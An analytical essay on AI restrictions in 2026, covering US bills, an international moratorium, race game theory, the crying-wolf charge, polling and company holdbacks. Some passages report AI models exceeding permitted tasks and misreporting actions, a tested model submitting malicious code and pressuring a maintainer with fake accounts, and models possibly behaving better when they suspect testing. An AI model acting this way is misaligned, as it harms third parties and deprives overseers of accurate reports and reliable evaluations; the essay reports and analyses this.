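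### Three bills in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law.

The clearest deployment limit is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the checks. Such a licensing system would steadily produce evidence. After a few years, the regulator might be able to report that it had examined 60 models and found serious faults in four, which would persuade more people than the fact that no disaster had happened.

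The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in July, according to Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Lori Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, sets no binding federal safety standards, and does not have Obernolte's formal support. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan had added a test based on revenue rather than computing power, which limited it to developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A revenue test is easy to check, but it would miss a small company with an efficient method.

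The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, announced an outline on 19 November (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others.

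The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A growth limit is a partial pause. For example, officials might measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, and let that length double at most once a year. A developer whose model could do eight hours of skilled work would then have to wait a year before building one that could do 16 hours.

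The public would feel a growth limit less than a pause because products would keep improving. Officials could publish the growth rate before and after the limit began, but this would only show that development had slowed. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The government would therefore have to report what safety researchers had achieved in the extra time.

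Measurement could be difficult here too. Barnett says it is hard to translate test scores into a level of risk. Limits on inputs are easier to check, but they share the weakness of the compute threshold. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even on the slowest estimate Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given ability falls about fivefold in that time, so a figure chosen today would be far too loose. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders halting work almost immediately, though these would be easier to defend if officials had said beforehand what would trigger them.

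### Proposals for an international moratorium

American law can do little about developers in other countries. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

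Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governments could enforce something similar. They would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check what the chips were doing, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Governments would also restrict research that made training more efficient, since otherwise the limit would fail within months. Each country would let others verify its compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

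This combines a compute cap with a pause, and it would leave much better records than a voluntary promise. But the ban on research would be very hard to police. Barnett suggests tracking the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the field and interviewing them regularly. That monitoring would accomplish much less if AI systems could do the research.

### Whether rivals would gain

Critics of a pause usually say that China would continue while the United States stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence, and argued that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He prefers slower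 development, together with chip export limits and safety talks with China.

One reply is Amodei's view, which Mowshowitz (2026) endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by all of them would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so the reply works for a short pause but not for one lasting years.

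In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply more boldly that a moratorium could serve each country's own interests. They model two countries that must each choose between racing and pausing. Winning the race safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. C is the harm of that catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win.

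If two equal countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82%, but it accepts the danger:

value of racing = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

If C is 1, racing is worth about 0.57 and the country races. If C is 2, racing is worth about 0.45 and the country pauses if it trusts its rival to do the same. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large C must be for a country to pause.

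| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal countries, winner takes all, winning less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | any value | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The last two rows show when the critics are right. If both countries put C at 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. If both put C at 4, the laggard pauses too. An American government defending a moratorium would therefore need evidence that Chinese leaders, as well as its own voters, fear losing control of AI. If the countries are equal and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, either a joint pause or a joint race could be stable, and which one happened would depend on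 trust.

Several of the model's assumptions favour a pause, including that pausing removes the danger completely and that a country that pauses can still win later. Its results therefore apply to careful development that ends in a safe superintelligence, not to a permanent ban or a pause in which safety research makes no progress. The 15% risk comes from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, but researchers have little evidence on this question. With a 5% risk, two equal countries would need a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6.

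Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although American presidents face an election every four years. They also assume that both countries judge C alike, that each chooses only once, and that the race ends when one of them wins. Two of the seven co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement calling for the ban.

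They argue that governments increasingly see C as large, citing open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety the same year. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so policy has not moved in only one direction.

A country must also be able to check whether its rival has paused. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Governments may be less willing to open military data centres. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records could reveal a good deal without a visit. But trained models are easier to hide than missiles, and these checks would be less reassuring if dangerous models needed less computing.

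### Dependence on AI and the price of waiting

The other main objection is that people will not accept restraint once they rely on AI. Barnett thinks that what people would lose by stopping will become more obvious as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may also value AI companions or new medical treatments, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying. He classes dependence as difficult to reverse, though lost jobs and misuse could also turn people against AI.

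Defenders can reply that a well-designed restriction would take away very little that people already have. Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing systems, and a deployment limit that applies before release withholds a product they have never tried. Withdrawing a system after millions of people have built their work around it would be much harder. A government that expects to need a deployment limit therefore has good reason to set it before launch, even without evidence from actual use. This reply is weaker for a long pause, because investors and patients would still lose improvements they had expected.

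Barnett addresses the political problem by proposing modest steps now that would keep restraint possible later. Governments could track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring devices, require developers to report on dangerous abilities, and start talking to rivals.

The break-even test also applies to preparing for a restriction. In an invented example, preparation costs 10, and a government without it would pay 300 more for a restriction it later found necessary. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the restriction is at least 3.3%, which many people who oppose a pause today might accept. Chip tracking also helps officials catch smugglers who evade export controls, whether or not superintelligence ever becomes a danger.

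The argument for acting early is harder to defend for more expensive measures. Barnett says nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise when restraint becomes impossible, and concludes that governments should not wait for clearer signs. A sceptic could answer that the same reasoning would have justified stopping AI at any time in the past ten years.

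## Answer the charge that AI warnings were false alarms

Some sceptics say that the case for stopping AI would have sounded just as good at any time in the past ten years. They are appealing to a track record in which people warned about AI systems, companies released them anyway, and no catastrophe followed. At *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit in December 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the newspaper, said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because people were discounting their predictions as "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

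Guo's comparison is weak because the earlier fears were of local harm. Some Victorian doctors thought railway travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. Roose's point is harder to answer because most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI, so they have to judge the people who make them.

### What the critics can fairly say

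Some proposals for regulating AI now look badly calibrated. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, recommended strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, including a commitment to pause or withdraw any model that its developer could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already published the weights of a model above that threshold. Developers have since used about a thousand times that much computing to train a single model.

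Critics also suspect the motives of people who warn about AI while building it. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism so exaggerated that it advertises the product. Jones criticizes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who estimated a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in roughly the next ten years. He complains that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking for evidence, and that talk of extinction may hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. People who want more control over AI companies therefore make the charge of crying wolf too, not just people who want less.

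Most AI warnings have also led to very little costly action, so nobody can say they wasted $100 billion, as critics say of Y2K. The damage, if any, is to the credibility of the next warning, and the tornado research suggests this effect is modest. To judge the two cases critics cite most, it helps to know what the people involved predicted, what they did and what happened.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

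GPT-2 was a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam.

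OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but it was less certain about the decision than people often recall. The announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", which are often attributed to it, and OpenAI wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped to gain time for a discussion of what laboratories should publish. Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement, still issues warnings about AI.

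OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In August, OpenAI (2019) said it expected to complete the release within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its plans. The swine flu planners of 1976 never said what would lead them to change their plans.

The delay produced some useful measurements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The medium version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last step added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, which showed that misuse was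 possible. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not know about every threat.

According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers thought the delay in releasing GPT-2 was a smart precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The lack of misuse before November could not settle this, because few people had the full model until then. Later evidence is better, because anyone could download GPT-2 by then and the restriction could no longer explain a lack of misuse. No notable wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. For this model, the warning looks like a false alarm, though the delay seems to have done little harm.

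Even if the danger had been real, the delay would also have prevented little harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own review, reports that students reproduced the model while the staged release was under way. A company that acts alone in withholding a model gains only the time others need to build a similar one.

However, the GPT-2 episode is poor evidence about later models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, and they have since done so. The episode is even weaker evidence about extinction risk, because OpenAI had warned about spam and fake news.

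### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

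No company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it more normal to voice deep fears about AI. A critic could fairly reply that asking for a pause without expecting one is a way to get attention, and Musk started his own AI company in 2023.

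The leading models have long since passed GPT-4, more than a billion people use AI, and there has been no catastrophe. Nobody can credit the pause for that, because there was no pause. The calm since 2023 therefore counts heavily against anyone who thought that the next model after GPT-4 would probably be disastrous. (Companies did test and restrict their models during those years. Anyone who credits these safeguards with the calm needs separate evidence, such as records of attacks that they blocked.)

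The letter did not make that prediction. It raised the dangers as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and gave no dates or probabilities. It called for developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and one can support putting that burden of proof on them while thinking that a disaster is unlikely.

The vagueness protected the letter from being proved wrong but weakened its case. If no event could contradict a warning, people have no reason to trust the next one from the same source. The proposal was vague as well. Soon after the letter appeared, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computing, but it did not specify the amount. It also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. The institute's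 precedent was the pause in some research on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Biologists halted some of these experiments in the 1970s until they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. That pause worked partly because the scientists running the experiments had agreed to stop.

The letter did make one claim about the present that outsiders could test. It said that nobody, including the developers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the most powerful systems. Tests in 2026 have produced evidence on this.

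### How much a quiet spell counts against a forecaster

Whether three calm years discredit a forecaster depends on the forecast. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that the forecaster is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. Suppose also that no precaution is in place and that the forecaster spreads the risk evenly over the period.

| Forecast of a catastrophe | Chance of three quiet years if the forecast is right | Belief in the forecast after three quiet years |
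|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 97% | 49% |
| 50% within ten years | 81% | 45% |
| 90% within ten years | 50% | 33% |
| 90% within three years | 10% | 9% |

The forecast in the first row has the same form as Hubinger's. Someone who made it three years ago would have lost almost no credibility since, while someone who had been nearly certain of a disaster by now would have lost most of it. Critics who accuse both of crying wolf ignore what each one said. Many warnings also concern systems more capable than today's, which puts most of the risk in later years and makes the lack of a disaster so far even weaker evidence against them. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody could call that forecast wrong before 2043.

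Critics can still fairly complain that a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years will look credible for a decade, whether or not the danger was ever real. Forecasters can answer this by also predicting what should happen sooner if they are right, such as more capable models deceiving testers or exceeding their instructions more often. These predictions can fail within a year or two, so the public can judge the forecasters without waiting for a catastrophe.

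### The objection to anticipatory governance

Some critics argue that governments cannot usefully restrict a technology before its effects appear, however honest the forecasters are. This dispute arose in California after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have created a state board to regulate advanced models. He asked researchers from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for advice. In a draft report in March 2025, they argued for "anticipatory governance" because, if capabilities advanced suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to mitigate.

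The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, sharply criticized the draft. It pointed out that the researchers warned of severe and irreversible harms but listed mostly familiar problems, such as malware, cloned voices, biased decisions and lost jobs. It saw no evidence that advanced models had changed any of these much, and it thought regulators should write rules for particular uses, such as flight control, rather than for models in general.

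The critique's main target was the draft's historical example. The researchers had written that early action could have made the internet secure, and cited the Morris worm, a program that spread through the network in 1988 by exploiting weaknesses that experts had supposedly identified decades earlier. According to the critique, the internet's basic protocol did not exist two decades before the worm. Regulators in 1975 could not have foreseen smartphones or a global public network, and telephone monopolies would have used any early controls to protect their revenue. The claim that officials should have acted in 1975 assumes they knew what we know today.

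This is a strong objection to any plan for managing AI over decades. It is much weaker against a restriction on a system a company is about to train or release, because, according to the same critique, anticipation can work over "three or four years at most". The critique also praises the draft's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other tools. The Cornell ratings of GPT-2 roughly measured the marginal risk of each version compared with the previous one.

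The group's statement that advanced models had not changed much has become harder to defend, at least for cyberattacks. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor.

### Companies that held back in 2026

Moonshot could have released a model that was even better at hacking. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on that test from 90.5% to 81%. The 9.5-point loss was about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

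A month earlier, OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. They measured whether the model stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

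These decisions are a partial answer to the accusation of criti-hype. A company that only wanted to advertise its power would have little reason to cancel a product or lower its own test score. Nor is "our model exceeded its instructions and misreported what it did" much of a boast. But the sacrifice may have been small. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty to sell. It released another model in the same line, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Moonshot's model, despite the filtering, led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, as Sebastian Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

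Outsiders can check Moonshot's decision more easily than OpenAI's. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so any laboratory can run the hacking test and see whether the model scores about 81%. To confirm the 90.5%, and so how much the filtering lowered the score, they would need the unfiltered version. OpenAI named the kinds of behaviour that had worsened, which is more informative than a general appeal to safety, but customers never received the model and cannot compare it with its predecessor. Publishing both models' scores on the two evaluations would help. Letting an independent body test the cancelled model would help more, because OpenAI had a commercial interest in how the public saw the decision.

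The public has better evidence about Moonshot's safeguard than about OpenAI's, but Moonshot's is weaker. Anyone who has Moonshot's weights can train the missing material back in, much as the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on propaganda. OpenAI's model is harder for others to alter because it stays on the company's own computers.

### A harm seen during a test

The clearest evidence so far that such dangers are real comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026 the institute tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

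The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Officials cannot rerun 1976 without the vaccine, but testers can put the same model in the same situation many times and change one thing. To check whether the model attacked because it took the exercise for a simulation, the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. When the testers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so being able to recognise the harm did not stop it.

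Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither account makes its publisher look good, since the institute had let a test reach a real target and Anthropic had built the model. Both are therefore more believable than a warning from someone who risks nothing by giving it.

The safeguards were off, however, so the incident does not show what the model would do for an ordinary customer. Malicious code in one project is also far from the loss of control feared in the pause letter. In September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) responded to a run of reports about AI's destructive power with the advice "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." Such incidents support the fear better than the regulation. They make it more likely that the danger is real, but a government still has to show that a particular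 restriction would reduce it at a reasonable cost.

The tests have a problem much like the preparedness paradox. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may only behave better when they suspect that someone is watching. Suppose, for example, that an old model never notices a test and attacks in 40% of runs, while a new one attacks in 10%. If the new model notices the test three times in four and never attacks when it does, then it attacks in 40% of the runs in which it notices nothing. Outside the laboratory, it would be as dangerous as the old one. A government that cites falling attack rates as proof that its rules are working should also publish how often the models suspected a test.

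### Restraint as an illegal agreement

Companies that hold back can also be accused of having no right to do so. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

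The suit does not depend on whether the danger is real. Courts are suspicious under competition law when rivals agree to limit what they sell, because customers can end up with less for their money. If four companies together slowed the improvement of their chatbots, subscribers might pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and their leaders could have expressed similar opinions in public without making one.

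The suit does expose a weakness in voluntary restraint. A company acting alone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is free to decide what it sells, but it risks losing customers to rivals that don't hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute hoped to solve this with a public commitment by all the laboratories, because it believed they wanted to pause but felt unable to do it alone. But an agreement to pause looks more like a cartel the more firmly it binds competitors.

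Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked specialists in competition law about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which conversations are legally safe, such as sharing test methods, but their guidance would not give companies public consent to withhold better products from customers.

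The objection is about who decided, a question of input legitimacy. Good evidence of danger would not answer it, because the subscribers could accept the evidence and still deny that four companies had the authority to act on it together. Congress has that authority, and companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. If Congress imposed the slowdown, its members would have to answer to voters for it, and would want to know how many voters support it.

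## Judge how firm public support for AI restrictions is

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The poll, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel built to represent the whole population.

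The result does not seem to depend on the exact question. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey that also recorded people who were not sure, 63% chose "too quickly" and only 2% "too slowly". Polls agree less about which age groups are most worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's account of the AP-NORC poll, reports that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people aged 60 and over. But in a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI regulation, voters under 35 were the least likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

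People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring. A government therefore has to find out which restrictions people would accept, what they would give up for them, and whether they would still support them after years without an accident.

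### A pause is popular until people can choose something milder

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how strongly support for AI restrictions depends on the alternative offered. On 10 and 11 June the institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was in effect a pause, a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. Another was "guardrails", meaning compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models. A third, "no regulation", would hold only users responsible for illegal activity.

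| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centre, or one with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centre, or one with guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 45. At least 42% of all voters, or two-thirds of those who had chosen the ban, did not choose it when the alternative was guardrails. Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the 2023 pause letter, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. Campaigners who quote only the support for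 a pause will overstate how many people insist on one.

The comparison with guardrails is also a little unfair to a pause. The full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the guardrails had to prevent AI from "evading human control", which assumes that developers know how to do that. Many people support a pause because they think developers don't, and a voter who came to share that view might choose differently. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. However, the institute presented that statement without an opposing argument, and people tend to agree with statements presented that way.

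Deployment limits had more support. Voters preferred a compulsory government safety review before release to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%, and 71% supported mandatory testing before release. There is much less polling on compute caps, and most voters have probably never considered a threshold such as 10^26 operations. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for a worldwide ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans, but averaged the answers with those on two other bans, including one on sentient robots, so the average is weak evidence of support for a cap.

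### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment can show how people weigh one feature of a policy against another, which a single question cannot. Participants choose between invented policies whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including at least 2,000 in each country.

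Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI. Governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents compared three pairs of proposals about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks in each area. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

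People chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often when its purpose was safety than when it was innovation, a gap roughly four times as large as for either of the other two features. They also slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. Because the features varied at random, the gap between safety and innovation must come from the wording, not from differences in who saw each proposal.

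The 12 points understate the preference somewhat. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so it could not affect the choice. A gap of 12 points means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. If the pairs with the same purpose are set aside, the share for safety in the rest is:

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 = about 0.61

When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people chose safety about six times in ten. That is a clear preference, but weaker than in polls that ask about caution alone. In December 2025, for example, Fox News found that eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach to AI, and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Careless answers may explain part of the difference, since they would pull the share towards one half, though Lundgren and Tallberg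 found similar results among respondents who passed an attention check.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05). This is weak evidence for a preference, and it does not show that Chinese people are indifferent. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference between the two. These results matter for the objection that a rival would carry on during a pause, because a joint pause would need support in both countries.

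People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. They also had a stronger preference for government control over company control, so they were not simply against regulation. Legislators and senior officials mostly come from this group, so they may find the case for a restriction less persuasive than their voters do.

None of the proposals prohibited anything, so respondents were not choosing a restriction with serious drawbacks. A rule that strengthens safety sounds good to almost anyone. On average, people rated even the less popular versions above the midpoint of the scale, including those meant to speed up innovation. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs regulation may therefore not have a particular limit in mind.

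### Who should impose the restriction

Even people who want a restriction may not trust the government or regulator that would impose it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling it. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party would do better.

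Agreement on who should decide depends on how many choices a poll offers. When the AI Policy Institute offered two, 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards and 24% wanted companies to. Fox News offered more, and voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). In a Future of Life Institute poll, adults most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to decide how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth.

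The public trusts neither party on AI, so a law that both parties support could avoid looking like one side's project. But distrust would still lead people to discount distant benefits.

### What people would give up

Pollsters have mentioned some downsides of restricting AI, but usually downsides for companies or the country. The AI Policy Institute told voters that critics feared red tape and slower innovation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The firm had found a similar result a year earlier, when it asked about American companies becoming less competitive. Both are real sacrifices, but few voters would notice them in their own lives soon.

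The 2025 Axios Harris poll has the closest question to one about delay. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if that led to mistakes. The question was about what companies should do, not what a government should make them do, and it didn't specify how long the delay would be. Someone who would accept a six-month delay to a medicine might not accept a ten-year one, especially if they had the disease.

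No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people how much they would personally pay, or how many years they would wait, for a government limit on AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner who wants the best for everyone would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure follows from the model's assumptions about the value of future life rather than from voters' answers, so a government could not use it as evidence that people would accept a tax of even 1%.

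More people probably stand to lose something from AI restrictions now, because more people use AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' use of AI had increased while their views of it had soured. Russell, Smith and Cousens's *Views of AI and data centers* (2025) found that in December 2025 half of Americans said they used AI tools at least once a week. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August 2026 half of Americans were worried about AI, and so were 48% of daily users. In the same survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. But a worried person who uses a chatbot every day at work may still object to a rule that makes the chatbot worse.

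Support for limiting unreleased models may therefore hold up better than support for withdrawing a product, though nobody has tested this directly with AI. In the disaster-spending survey, price made little difference to support for the dam, but respondents lost nothing they already had.

### Support after a quiet outcome

Pollsters have asked about AI restrictions while AI was constantly in the news and before any broad restriction existed, which is when precaution is easiest to defend. A government would still need that support two or three years after imposing restrictions, when people had felt the drawbacks and seen no disaster.

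Opinion about AI can change quickly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten US adults said AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved for two years before that. Gallup (2026) also found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 and 2024. Views that worsen this much in a year can probably recover as quickly once people feel safe. Similarly, support for spending on disaster prevention fell as COVID-19 became less prominent.

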